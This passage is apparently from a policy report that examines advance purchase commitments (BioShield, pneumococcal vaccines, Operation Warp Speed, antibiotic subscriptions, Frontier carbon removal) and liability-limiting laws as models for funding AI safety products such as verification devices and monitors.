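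The investment condition in the previous section is therefore too weak for a large company. It requires only that a project earn the required return, but a company with a limited number of experienced scientists needs the project to beat its best alternative. Suppose those scientists could earn an expected $50 million more, in today's money, on a commercial drug. With the odds and delay used earlier for the verification device, the government would have to promise about $281 million more to match that. A small firm with no commercial drug to work on doesn't need this premium, but AI companies whose engineers already work on very profitable products probably would.

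The size of the fund fits this explanation. Guyton and colleagues compare its $5.6 billion with a cost of $1.2–1.3 billion to develop one new drug. Split equally among 13 threats, the fund comes to about $430 million each. The comparison is a little unfair, because such estimates normally include the cost of failed candidates, and the government was paying for some of the research separately. But a fixed order for a stockpile also offered little chance of an unusually large profit. Drug companies rely on a few very successful drugs, because about 70% of those that reach the market never earn back their research costs.

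Companies have a reason to tell the government that it pays too little, so what they did is better evidence than what they said in interviews. Large vaccine makers readily joined the government's pandemic flu programme. They already made seasonal flu vaccine, which sells every year, and could adapt it, whereas an anthrax vaccine had no such market. The comparison is imperfect because flu vaccine was also a familiar product that regulators knew how to license. Still, it suggests that working for the government was not in itself what kept these companies away. For AI, a monitor that developers also want for ordinary reliability is closer to flu vaccine, while a device for checking an international agreement is closer to anthrax vaccine.

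Development risk was high, but it is a less convincing reason for the absence of large companies. *Renewing the Project BioShield Act* (Kadlec, 2013) reports that even at the 50 largest drug companies, only about one candidate in six gets through human trials to a licence. About two-thirds of failures come in the final stage of trials or later, when the firm has already spent most of the money. But a large company can spread that risk over many products, and a small one often can't. If risk had been the main obstacle, small firms would probably have stayed away first. Risk does explain why the firms that came were likely to get into trouble. Before VaxGen's contract collapsed, a GAO official had warned Congress that payment on delivery put the whole financial burden on the contractor (reported in Government Executive's *Continuing flaws in anthrax programs cited*, 2006).

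Uncertainty about what the FDA would accept was a more general deterrent. Researchers can't ethically infect people with anthrax to test a treatment, so the FDA judges effectiveness from animal studies. By early 2010 it had approved no entirely new product in this way, and good animal models did not exist for many of the threats. Large companies' greater experience with regulators helps less when the regulator is also new to the problem.

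Kadlec lists fear of lawsuits among the things companies want settled before they invest. A company that vaccinates millions of healthy people could face many claims over side effects. Congress passed a statute in 2005 to protect the makers of countermeasures, but large companies were still missing in 2010. Guyton and colleagues name three conditions for attracting them: clear requirements, a clear route to approval, and an adequate return. Liability protection is not on their list. It may have been necessary, and liability might have come up more often in the interviews without the statute, but protection clearly wasn't enough to attract large companies.

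The government was also the only buyer, and it decided how much to order and what to accept. A signed contract fixed the price of the first order, which gave some protection against hold-up, but it did not guarantee another order. Stockpiled vaccines expire, so a maker could hope for repeat sales, but a company deciding whether to keep a factory open would want more certainty. One interviewee in the 2010 paper complained of a customer "reserving the right to change its mind". Small and large firms both faced this problem, though small firms had fewer other customers.

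Then there is the money that Congress moved. By 2011 it had taken $1.461 billion out of the fund, or 26%:

| Where the money went | Amount ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Late-stage development of countermeasures | 995 |
| Basic research | 304 |
| Pandemic flu | 137 |
| Cancelled funding | 25 |

All but $25 million of the transfers happened in 2009 or later, so they cannot explain who bid for the VaxGen contract or why large companies ignored the programme in its first years, though they could have put off later entrants. Guyton and colleagues argue that the transfers made the government look less committed, and that firms also worried about what would happen after 2013. New drugs can take 10–15 years to develop. A firm that began a 14-year project in 2008 would not come within eight years of delivery until 2014, after the fund had expired.

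More than two-thirds of the transferred money went to help firms finish developing countermeasures, so the transfers weren't simply a loss for industry. A company in the middle of its trials might well have preferred this help to a larger purchase fund, though one that was nearly ready to sell would not have.

Of these explanations, the one that best fits the evidence is that BioShield offered lower returns than other projects. It explains why large companies stayed away from the start, why small ones took part, and why the response to pandemic flu was different.

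### The repair of 2006

Congress changed the programme in the same month that HHS cancelled the VaxGen contract. The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) within HHS to pay for late-stage development and manage BioShield purchases. The law also allowed milestone payments of up to half a contract's value before delivery. On a contract the size of VaxGen's, those payments could have reached $439 million.

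A milestone payment would reduce the margin the government must promise on delivery of the verification device. Suppose the device has a 50% chance of passing an important test after one year and, if it passes, a 60% chance of succeeding, which gives the same 30% overall. If the government pays $50 million when the device passes the test, the margin falls from $338 million to about $228 million. A successful firm then gets $278 million in total, $60 million less than before, but the government risks losing $50 million on a device that passes the test and later fails. The firm must still find the money to reach the test.

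BARDA's development funding can help with those early costs. It also lets the government learn about a product before placing a large order, which was roughly what NIAID had been trying to do with VaxGen. But BARDA's fund depended on annual votes in Congress, unlike the ten-year purchase fund, and from 2009 Congress used money from the purchase fund to support BARDA's.

The reform brought in few new suppliers. Of the seven firms with surviving contracts in 2011, five had won their first award before the reform, and only Bavarian Nordic (2007) and SIGA (2011) won theirs afterwards. This is a harsh test, because drug development is slow and a firm that joined BARDA's programme in 2008 might not have been ready for a purchase contract by 2011. Kadlec counted 80 other candidate products in advanced development by January 2013. This suggests development funding reached many more projects than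 purchase contracts did, though one firm may have had several candidates, and starting a project is much easier than finishing it.

### What the programme delivered

By January 2013 HHS had awarded 11 contracts worth $2.686 billion to seven companies, according to Kadlec, whose paper argues for renewing Project BioShield. HHS had bought eight countermeasures. The FDA had licensed five of them, including an anthrax antitoxin in December 2012, and Kadlec expected it to license the other three by 2016.

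These are real results for products with almost no commercial market. They are weaker evidence for pull funding alone, because the government also paid for research and late-stage development, and one of the licensed products was Emergent's old anthrax vaccine. Similar caution applies to Kadlec's figure of more than 50 million doses, because orders for Emergent's vaccine and Bavarian Nordic's smallpox vaccine account for nearly 49 million, and most of those were for Emergent's. The purchases did not include the new anthrax vaccine, which had been BioShield's first and largest order.

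The ten-year fund was due to expire in September 2013. Congress kept the programme going, but BioShield lost its multi-year funding. Firms with signed contracts could still rely on them, but firms at an earlier stage now had to guess whether Congress would vote the money in the year their product was ready.

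## What did the more successful purchase programmes do differently?

BioShield attracted mostly small firms, and its first and largest order produced no vaccine. Two later programmes did much better. A $1.5 billion fund helped new pneumococcal vaccines reach poor countries a year after they reached rich ones, and Operation Warp Speed had two COVID vaccines in use within eight months of its launch. In both cases the firms also had other customers, so the purchase guarantee didn't have to cover all their costs. Britain's antibiotic subscriptions and Frontier, a group of companies that buys carbon removal, both began in 2022, and their results are less clear.

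| Programme | Money | Price rule | Suppliers | Result | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumococcal vaccine commitment, 2009–2020 | $1.5 billion | $7.00 a dose for about the first fifth of each contract, then at most $3.50 | Two from 2010, a third from June 2020 | In use in 60 poor countries by 2016 | Did donors overpay, and would the vaccine have spread almost as fast anyway? |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | About $10.8 billion in early contracts | Separate terms for each firm | Six | Three vaccines authorised by February 2021 | Did firms need the promise when the whole world wanted to buy? |
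| UK antibiotic subscriptions, from 2022 | Up to £10 million a year per drug in the pilot | Fixed yearly fee, however much the health service uses | Two in the pilot | Steady income for two existing drugs | Can one country pay enough to affect research? |
| Frontier, from 2022 | $1.8 billion pledged, $679 million contracted | Separate price for each firm, mostly payable on delivery | Dozens | About 5% of contracted tons delivered by October 2026 | How much of the industry's growth did Frontier cause? |

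### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that it killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. A vaccine had been on sale since 2000, but it was expensive and designed for the strains found in rich countries. GSK and Pfizer were running late-stage trials of vaccines better suited to developing countries. Five governments and the Gates Foundation put up the $1.5 billion. Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, ran the programme, and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, bought the vaccines.

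Each contract lasted up to ten years. The firm accepted a long-run "tail price" of no more than $3.50 a dose, and the fund paid another $3.50 a dose until the firm's share of the subsidy ran out. According to Gavi's *1st supply agreements*, GSK and Pfizer each committed in March 2010 to supply 30 million doses a year, which entitled each to $225 million in subsidy. That was enough to top up 64 million doses, about 21% of the 300 million in a ten-year contract. If UNICEF bought all 300 million at the original prices, each firm would take in $1.275 billion, or $4.25 a dose on average. The subsidy would therefore add only about a fifth to what the firm earned at the tail price.

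UNICEF promised to buy only a minority of those doses. Its standard commitment was 20% of a year's supply in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third, or less than half of one year's supply in total. In 2013 Gavi guaranteed payment for 80% of the quantities in Pfizer's contracts for 2013–2015, and Pfizer lowered its tail price to $3.40 and then $3.30. The firmer promise seems to have been worth up to 20 cents a dose to Pfizer, though the company was also under public pressure to charge less.

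The fullest independent evaluation is Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), which Gavi's secretariat commissioned. Pneumococcal vaccines reached 53 Gavi countries in six years. Vaccines against Hib, which causes meningitis, and rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, each reached only 19 countries in the same length of time.

The evaluators found very little effect on research. GSK and Pfizer brought their vaccines to market on the timeline they had expected before the fund existed. They had already planned to add some factory capacity for other customers, but each added more because of its contracts under the fund. The final evaluation, which Gavi published after the programme closed, likewise found more supply but no evidence of faster research on new vaccines. It also concluded that the fund had encouraged multi-dose vials,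 which cost less per dose.

It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway. Kremer and colleagues compare the programme with rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an advance market commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. At the rotavirus pace, the programme would have missed 67 million infants. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a valid control, and *Unjournal Evals*, an overview of outside reviews of the paper, describes its figures as spreadsheet estimates. Pneumococcal vaccine also had other advantages, including a strong WHO recommendation and an earlier campaign to make governments aware of the disease. By March 2015 Gavi had spent $1.184 billion of other money on the vaccine, compared with $851 million from the fund.

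Kremer and colleagues argue that the vaccine is so cost-effective, at about $83 per year of healthy life saved, that the fund was worthwhile if there was even a small chance that it sped things up. This is a good argument against doing nothing, but it doesn't show that the fund did better than giving Gavi the $1.5 billion to buy vaccine in the ordinary way. Boston Consulting Group's partial answer is that the fund's novelty probably attracted money that donors wouldn't otherwise have given.

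### The case against the fund

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) argues in its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) that the donors chose the wrong problem, because the research had largely been done and poor countries lacked the vaccine because of its price. MSF says that the people who set the price knew too little about production costs, and that countries may struggle to pay even the tail price once they lose Gavi's support. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the money, and the programme did nothing to transfer the technology to manufacturers in developing countries. An executive at one of these, the Serum Institute of India, recalled predicting that big companies would take most of the money, with "maybe a few crumbs left for us".

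Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the fund, reply that production cost is the wrong benchmark for the price. A firm must also pay for its factory, and it may worry that richer countries will demand the same low price. Lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more a dose outside the programme, and the American government was paying $137. But they concede that at least one of the two firms would probably have accepted less from the start. Both took part, although one probably had much higher costs, and both stayed when the price fell to $2.90.

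The donors probably overpaid, though they couldn't easily have known how much less they could offer without losing a supplier. MSF is right about research, since neither evaluation found that development had sped up, which was the first of the programme's official objectives. Gavi (2020) nonetheless claimed in a press release that the mechanism had "achieved everything it set out to do".

MSF also blames the programme's design for shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine in 23 countries. The shortages arose partly because UNICEF ordered less than its own forecasts to keep some of the fund available to attract a third supplier. Boston Consulting Group concludes that GSK and Pfizer expanded less as a result.

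The third supplier, the Serum Institute, started work on its vaccine in 2008 with help from the non-profit PATH and push funding from the Gates Foundation, but it didn't sign a contract until June 2020. It charged $2.00 a dose, about 31% less than the previous lowest price, and received 5% of the fund. *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* (Usher, 2020) reports that donors moved all the remaining money to COVID vaccines two days after the contract was signed. The contract figures imply that this was about $188 million. Any fourth firm developing a vaccine in the hope of winning some of that money would have lost its chance.

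The cheapest pneumococcal vaccine has spread slowly. By 2025, 71% of the world's infants were getting three doses of some pneumococcal vaccine (Secure PCV, *Historic Milestone*), but only nine low- and middle-income countries use the cheapest one (Secure PCV, *What's New in Pneumococcal Disease Control*, 2026).

### Operation Warp Speed

When the American government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020, nobody knew which kind of COVID vaccine would work. It signed large contracts with six firms or partnerships:

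| Firm | Development money | First order | Authorised in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, with BioNTech | None | $1.95 billion for 100 million doses | December 2020 |
| Moderna | $955 million | $1.53 billion for 100 million doses | December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | $456 million | $1 billion for 100 million doses | February 2021 |
| Novavax | Part of the order | $1.6 billion for 100 million doses | July 2022 |
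| AstraZeneca | Part of the order | Up to $1.2 billion for 300 million doses | Never |
| Sanofi and GSK | Part of the order | Up to $2.1 billion for 100 million doses | Never |

The government helped every company except Pfizer pay for trials, factories or early production before knowing whether the vaccines worked. Pfizer's contract was closer to a pure purchase guarantee, because the government would pay only for doses delivered after the FDA had authorised the vaccine.

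Sanofi and GSK had to postpone their vaccine in December 2020 because it produced a weak immune response in older people. Merck, which had a much smaller development contract, abandoned both its candidates the following month. If the government had chosen one of the six firms in the table at random, it would have had only an even chance of an authorised vaccine by the end of February 2021. However, up to $4.9 billion of the $10.8 billion was for vaccines that came late or never reached American patients. This was cheap insurance in a pandemic that cost the economy far more every month. The case for paying six firms at once is weaker when the harm from waiting is smaller.

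Like VaxGen, Moderna had never brought a product to market. But Moderna had nearly $1 billion in government development funding and could expect customers around the world, while VaxGen had a fixed-price contract and a single buyer. Moderna's technology also turned out to work extremely well, which no contract could have guaranteed.

The American promise to buy vaccines probably did not persuade large companies to start developing them. Pfizer turned down American development money, though its partner BioNTech accepted a German grant, and every rich country was looking for vaccine to buy. The money probably had more effect on how soon firms built factories and whether smaller companies could afford large trials. Manufacturers also had legal immunity, which makes the money's effect even harder to isolate.

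### Antibiotic subscriptions

A new antibiotic is hard to sell because doctors should use it as little as possible, to slow the spread of resistance. Shlaes and Bradford (2018), in *Antibiotics—From There to Where?*, report that antibiotics launched since 2009 each had sales of between $9 million and $119 million a year. All the large drug companies were researching antibiotics in 1990, but only six still were by 2018.

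Governments mostly responded with push funding, which attracted firms, but rarely large ones. *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research* (Wasan, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports that 217 antibacterial projects were in preclinical development by September 2021, and that micro, small and medium-sized developers accounted for 84% of the activity. One small company, Achaogen, had public and charitable support from early research through clinical trials. Its antibiotic, plazomicin, was approved, but the company then went bankrupt because it couldn't sell enough. Its funders included BARDA, the agency that Congress created to repair BioShield. The government had learned to support firms through development, but in this case nobody had arranged for a buyer.

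A subscription is meant to give an antibiotic's maker a guaranteed customer. In 2022 the health service in England began paying a fixed fee of up to £10 million a year, for up to ten years, for each of two antibiotics, Shionogi's cefiderocol and Pfizer's ceftazidime-avibactam. The fee doesn't depend on how many patients take the drug, so the company has no reason to encourage overuse or to worry if doctors keep the drug in reserve. Britain has since opened the scheme to more drugs, with fees between £5 million and £20 million a year.

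Both pilot drugs were already on the market, so the subscriptions can't have caused their development. The subscriptions are meant to convince companies that the next antibiotic will be profitable, but the payments are small for that purpose. At a required return of 10%, ten yearly payments of £10 million are worth about £61 million when they begin. A company starting research today must discount that again for the years of development and the chance of failure. Wasan and colleagues put the average lifetime value of a new antibiotic project at minus $50 million, compared with plus $1.15 billion for a new musculoskeletal drug. A payment that only raised the value of an antibiotic project to zero would still leave a large company with much more valuable projects to pursue, which was also BioShield's problem.

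Supporters of the British scheme hoped that other countries would add similar payments, since they never expected one medium-sized country to pay for the whole world's antibiotics. The United States matters most because of the size of its drug market. The PASTEUR Act would create American subscriptions worth between $750 million and $3 billion per drug. Members of Congress have introduced versions since 2020, but the bill has stalled. The 2023 version had a budget of $6 billion, enough for between two and eight drugs. Contracts of that size could change a large company's plans, but a company can't finance a trial by relying on a bill that might never pass.

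### Frontier's carbon removal contracts

Unlike the other three, Frontier gets its money from private companies. Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey founded it in 2022 with pledges of just under $1 billion to buy permanent removal of carbon dioxide from the air. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) announced a second round, with the AI developer Anthropic among the buyers.

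Frontier describes itself as an advance market commitment, but it negotiates a price with each supplier, so its larger deals are really advance purchase agreements. Axios' *Big corporate deals bolster efforts to corral carbon* (2023) reports that CarbonCapture would receive $20 million for 45,500 tons of carbon removal by 2028, or about $440 a ton. Frontier's small prepurchases from earlier-stage companies work more like push funding. Frontier's *Annual update 2025* (2026) reports that prepurchases made up only about $10 million of that year's $264 million in new contracts.

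As of October 2026, Frontier's *Progress* page lists 91,837 tons of carbon removal delivered out of 1,835,427 contracted, at an average contract price of about $370 a ton. The 5% delivered does not indicate failure, because many contracts run for years and suppliers are still building their plants. Deliveries are growing quickly: Latitude Media's *Is Frontier succeeding in creating demand for carbon removal* found 1,716 tons delivered as of 2024, and about 70% of the current total has arrived since November 2025. But some suppliers have delivered late or fallen short. Frontier's explanations include equipment that performed worse at larger scale, long waits for underground storage, and slow verification.

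As evidence of its influence, Frontier's *Annual update 2024* says its buyers were the supplier's first customer in 26 of 33 prepurchases. In 9 of its 11 larger deals for future deliveries, they were the first to sign a deal of that kind with the supplier. This suggests Frontier had some influence, but those suppliers might have found another customer a little later. Frontier also reports that the field grew from a dozen or so companies in 2022 to hundreds in 2026, and that more than 350 new corporate buyers have bought almost four million tons, more than twice what Frontier has contracted. Frontier may have encouraged those buyers, or they might have bought anyway. Nearly all of these figures are Frontier's own, and there is no comparison group.

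### Which features go with entry?

Even with BioShield included, five programmes are too few to separate the effects of their features. None had a control group, and their features tend to occur together. The pneumococcal fund had nearly finished products, large suppliers and a well-understood approval process. The fund and the British subscriptions also had easier targets than BioShield. A programme that buys a nearly finished product will tend to look successful even if its promise to buy changed very little.

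With that caution, how close a product is to market seems to matter a great deal. None of these programmes is evidence that a promise to buy can, on its own, produce a technically difficult product from an early stage. Boston Consulting Group draws a similar lesson from the slow progress of the other pneumococcal vaccines, though it notes that the fund was never a true test of early-stage research. COVID vaccines were the most impressive case because nobody had one when the pandemic began, but researchers had already spent years on the underlying methods.

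Having other customers probably did more than the size of the promised purchases to bring large companies into the pneumococcal and COVID programmes. VaxGen's order was worth $877.5 million and each of the first pneumococcal contracts up to $1.275 billion, so the sums were not enormously different. But GSK and Pfizer could recover their research costs in rich countries, so the fund only had to make it worthwhile to serve poor countries as well. The maker of an anthrax vaccine had to recover all its costs from one government. Other customers also give a firm income to fall back on if the government changes its mind.

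Push money seems to matter most for firms that have little cash of their own. Moderna, Novavax and the Serum Institute all received it, while Pfizer managed without any from the American government. Firms that get push money still need a customer, as Achaogen discovered, and they can still be slow, since the Serum Institute took twelve years.

Funding several suppliers protected the COVID programme against failure. In the pneumococcal programme, where two good vaccines were about to arrive, reserving money for a third contributed to shortages and did little for price competition until the last few months. Kremer and colleagues add that reserving money for later entrants raises the total reward needed to bring about a new invention. Frontier is moving towards fewer suppliers as it learns which methods work. It began with many small commitments and now plans 10 to 15 larger ones, with contracts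 of eight to ten years.

Firms also need to know what will count as success. In June 2020 the FDA said it would expect a COVID vaccine to be at least 50% effective, and Pfizer signed its contract the following month. VaxGen had to sign without such guidance. Carbon removal had no independent registries for permanent methods in 2022, so buyers and suppliers had to work out how to measure the product while already trading it. A government buying AI verification devices would probably start from a similar position. Four years on, carbon removal has registries and accepted measurement rules for its main methods, though verification delays still held up some of Frontier's deliveries in 2025.

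## Have liability limits brought safety products to market before?

The COVID vaccine makers' legal immunity came from a 2005 law on medical countermeasures. Congress had already limited liability for nuclear power in 1957, childhood vaccines in 1986 and anti-terrorism products in 2002. There is fairly good evidence that fear of lawsuits can drive a useful product off the market, but much weaker evidence that limiting liability leads to new products.

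### Why a firm might refuse to sell protection

The maker of a safety product can face claims far larger than its earnings, even for a disaster that was mostly someone else's fault. Under the traditional rule of joint and several liability, a defendant that was only partly to blame may have to pay all the damages if the other defendants can't.

Suppose an AI monitor earns its maker $3 million a year, and each year there is a 1 in 200 chance of a disaster for which the maker would owe $2 billion. The maker's expected damages are $10 million a year. A company rich enough to pay the $2 billion would lose money on average by selling the monitor, even if the monitor prevented far more than $10 million of harm a year.

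A small firm with assets of $20 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $100,000 a year, and by that measure it should sell the product. It may still refuse, because its owners don't want to risk the whole company, because customers insist on insurance it can't afford, or because legal costs could ruin it even if it won. But fear of damages should deter rich companies more than poor ones, especially rich companies for which the safety product is a sideline.

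A liability cap of $50 million would cut the rich company's expected loss to $250,000 a year and make the monitor profitable. If the law also required $50 million of insurance, the small firm would pay at least $250,000 a year for it, more than it stood to lose before. The insurance would protect the firm's other assets and let victims collect $50 million instead of $20 million. A cap tied to insurance can therefore help the victims of a judgment-proof firm, but it greatly reduces what a rich firm's victims can collect.

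The four American laws set the limit in different ways:

| Law | Whom it protects | What injured people can claim | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act, 1957 | Nuclear operators and their suppliers | Damages up to the industry's combined insurance | A federal licence and compulsory insurance |
| National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, 1986 | Makers of listed vaccines, and those who give them | Payment from a no-fault fund, then a limited right to sue | The vaccine is on a federal list |
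| SAFETY Act, 2002 | Sellers and users of approved anti-terrorism products | Damages from the seller up to its required insurance, or nothing | Federal approval of the product |
| PREP Act, 2005 | Makers, distributors and users of medical countermeasures | Payment from a federal fund, and a lawsuit only for wilful misconduct | A federal declaration covers the product |

### The SAFETY Act

Congress passed the Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies (SAFETY) Act after the attacks of September 2001. The act offers two levels of liability protection. *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act* (Ramish, Bolinger and Dickinson, 2026), a guide for a law firm's clients, describes both.

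At the first level, designation, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decides how much liability insurance the seller must carry, and that amount caps damages. Victims can sue only in federal court and can't claim punitive damages. The seller pays damages only in proportion to its share of the blame, and the court deducts from the award anything the victims receive from other sources.

If DHS also certifies the product, courts presume that the government contractor defence applies. This defence normally protects firms that build equipment to the government's specifications, but a certified seller can use it even if all its customers are private. If the defence succeeds, the seller pays nothing. Victims can defeat the presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when giving information to DHS.

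The programme started slowly and then grew. According to an early DHS application kit, over 90 products had gained protection since March 2005. The Heritage Foundation's *Expand the SAFETY Act to Make the U.S. More Secure* (2017) reported nearly 900 successful applications, and HSToday reports that DHS passed 1,000 approved technologies about 15 years after approvals began. Ramish and colleagues write of "thousands", which is probably too high, since DHS expects only about 130 designation applications a year.

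Applying for SAFETY Act designation is not especially expensive. DHS's *Supporting Statement for SAFETY Act* estimates that an application takes 80 hours of work, or $8,000 at its assumed wage, and notes that small businesses make up a large portion of applicants. DHS aims to decide within 120 days, but the National Law Review's *SAFETY Act Part III* (2024) gives an average of about 170 days.

The number of approvals shows that firms value the protection, but not that they would have stayed out of the market without it. ExecutiveGov's *DHS OKs 1,000th Anti-Terrorism Product Under SAFETY Act* lists a product's prospects of deployment without protection among DHS's criteria, but applicants have an incentive to say that those prospects are poor.

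Most approvals go to products that already exist, because the seller has to show that the product worked in operational testing or earlier use. The ten latest entries in DHS's *Designations* include a steel fence, event staff, a cargo-screening facility, and security programmes for two stadiums and an office tower. The stadiums would have had security without liability protection, though perhaps less of it. A separate designation covers products that still need testing. Protection is more likely to affect whether a firm finishes developing these products, but DHS expects only about 20 applications a year for this designation.

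Uptake among cybersecurity firms was low. The Heritage Foundation's report, co-written by a partner in a law firm, says that only a fraction of the approvals up to 2017 went to cyber products. It attributes this to the industry's late awareness of the threat and a mistaken belief that the Act excludes cyber attacks. It also mentions worry that the protection formally begins only when the Secretary of Homeland Security declares an "act of terrorism". Ramish and colleagues report growing interest from cyber firms, but none of the ten latest designations is for a cyber-defence product.

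This trigger would be a bigger problem for AI because the legal definition requires an unlawful act and a means intended to cause harm. A monitor that failed to stop an accident would probably get no protection. The definition doesn't require a terrorist group, though, so it could cover a criminal using an AI model to attack a power grid.

The most important attempt to use the Act in court ended without a ruling on whether it applied. In October 2017 a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel owned by MGM Resorts killed 58 people at a music festival. More than 4,400 people brought claims against MGM, according to *MGM Resorts Negotiates Settlement of Mass Shooting Litigation*, by MGM's law firm, Munger, Tolles & Olson. DHS had certified the services of CSC, a security contractor. In 2018 MGM sued hundreds of the victims, asking federal courts to declare that the Act also protected MGM. No court had tested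 the law before, according to CFJC Today's *MGM turns to never-tested law to sue Vegas shooting victims*.

MGM's argument had two weaknesses. DHS had not designated the shooting as terrorism. In the ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law to sue Las Vegas mass shooting*, a specialist also said that the certification covered only CSC's services, not MGM's own security. JD Supra reports that in October 2019 MGM announced a settlement of up to $800 million. A firm deciding whether to develop a product may therefore discount the liability protection, just as it discounts a purchase guarantee that the government might not honour.

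The programme was still running in autumn 2026. Designation usually lasts five years, though a product deployed during that time stays protected for as long as it is in use. Slow reviews can leave a gap before renewal, which would affect new sales. A Senate bill from July 2025, summarised in BillTrack50's *Extending Anti-Terrorism Protections Act of 2025* (2025), would let DHS extend protection while it considers a renewal, if the seller applied at least 165 days before expiry. The bill was still in committee in February 2026.

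The Act lets victims sue only the seller, so it also protects the seller's customers. Ramish and colleagues give the example of an airport that uses a certified body scanner and so cannot be sued over it. If Congress copied this rule for AI, a frontier developer that bought a certified monitor could not be sued over the monitor's failures, and would have less reason to choose a good monitor over a cheap one with the right certificate. The Act's protection for customers may have limits, since some airports and stadiums seek their own approval to cover how they use and combine products.

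### The PREP Act

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act protects firms more completely than designation under the SAFETY Act does. Congress passed it in December 2005, partly because BioShield firms feared lawsuits. It takes effect for a product when the Secretary of Health and Human Services declares that a disease or other threat is, or could become, a public health emergency. Manufacturers, distributors and the people who administer the product are then immune from almost all claims under federal and state law.

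The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. A claimant must show by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew there was no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. Gross negligence is not enough. For conduct that the FDA regulates, the claimant can sue the manufacturer only if the government has already taken enforcement action, so if the regulator misses a problem, the claimant may be unable to sue over it.

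People with serious injuries can apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, a fund run by the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). By June 2026 it had received 14,760 claims and decided 8,004, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026):

| Decision | Claims |
|---|---|
| Eligible for compensation | 149 |
| Denied: medical records not submitted | 3,081 |
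| Denied: missed the filing deadline | 2,673 |
| Denied: insufficient proof or no covered injury | 1,682 |
| Denied: product not covered or not specified | 419 |

HRSA had paid 90 of the 149 eligible claims. About 73% of the denials were for missing records or late filing. Of the roughly 1,830 claims that were either found eligible or denied because of the injury or its cause, 8% were eligible.

These figures don't prove that HRSA wrongly turned people away, because an illness that follows a vaccination may have another cause, and people who never sent their medical records may have had weak claims. But the procedure is demanding. GAO's *Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation*, published in December 2024, explains that people must file within a year of receiving the product and can't appeal to a court. Claims that went through medical review took 24 months on average.

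The fund had paid about $6.5 million by June 2024, only about $419,000 of it for COVID products. Individual payments ranged from $31 to about $2.3 million. Injured people and their health insurers have therefore borne most of the uncompensated loss, and would have done so even if a manufacturer had been careless.

The fund's strictness does nothing to attract manufacturers, because they have immunity and pay none of the compensation whether an injured person receives $31 or $2 million. The $6.5 million is less than 0.1% of the value of Operation Warp Speed's early vaccine contracts, so the government could have compensated people far more generously without weakening the incentive or adding much to the programme's cost.

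Large drug companies were absent from BioShield in 2010, but this is only weak evidence that the Act failed to attract them. According to GAO's list, the declarations for anthrax, smallpox and botulinum toxin started in October 2008, so the companies had had declared protection for less than two years. That is a short time in drug development, although they could have anticipated the protection.

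For COVID, the declaration granting immunity came in March 2020, before the large vaccine contracts. Immunity may have been essential for firms vaccinating much of the population within a year, since even a tiny rate of side effects would have produced many claims. But every manufacturer also had enormous demand, and most had public money, so there is no way to tell from the American programme which firms would have refused to sell without immunity.

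### Childhood vaccines

The best evidence that lawsuits can take a useful product off the market comes from the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. In the early 1980s, many parents sued, believing the vaccine had injured their children, and two of the three American manufacturers stopped selling it. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011).

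Unlike BioShield's anthrax vaccine, this vaccine already existed and had steady demand, so the lack of a market can't explain why firms left. The manufacturers were established companies with other products to protect, which fits the calculation for the rich company above. Lederle estimated possible claims, not what courts would have awarded, but a board deciding whether to keep selling a vaccine has to consider the bad outcomes.

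Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. People seeking compensation must first file a petition in the Court of Federal Claims against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the manufacturer. PolicyRisk's *Fresh Batch of Vaccine Injury Claims Hits Federal List* explains that the scheme pays without proof of fault. An official table lists injuries and how soon each must appear, and petitioners must prove causation only if their injury does not meet the table's terms. HRSA's *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program Monthly Statistics Report* (2026) describes three routes to payment: the government can concede the claim, a judge or court-appointed special master can decide it, or the two sides can settle.

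A tax on each dose pays for the 1986 vaccine compensation scheme, which spreads the cost across everyone who buys vaccines. The scheme has paid out more than $5 billion since 1988. That total isn't directly comparable with the PREP Act fund's, because the scheme covers routine vaccines given every year, but its petitioners also have access to a court and much more time to file than PREP Act claimants do. The scheme suggests that a government can protect manufacturers without leaving injured people to bear nearly all of their losses.

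The Act probably helped keep manufacturers in the market, but how many new vaccines it led to is less clear. Many arrived in the following decades, but they sold at much higher prices than the old ones, and from 1994 the federal government bought vaccines for children whose families couldn't easily pay. A company planning a new vaccine in 1995 could therefore expect higher revenue as well as a lower risk of lawsuits.

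### Nuclear power

In the 1950s, private insurers offered power companies about $60 million of coverage per reactor, far less than a serious accident could cost. The companies told Congress they would not build reactors without more protection. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy the available private insurance, promised a government indemnity for the next $500 million, and capped liability at the combined $560 million.

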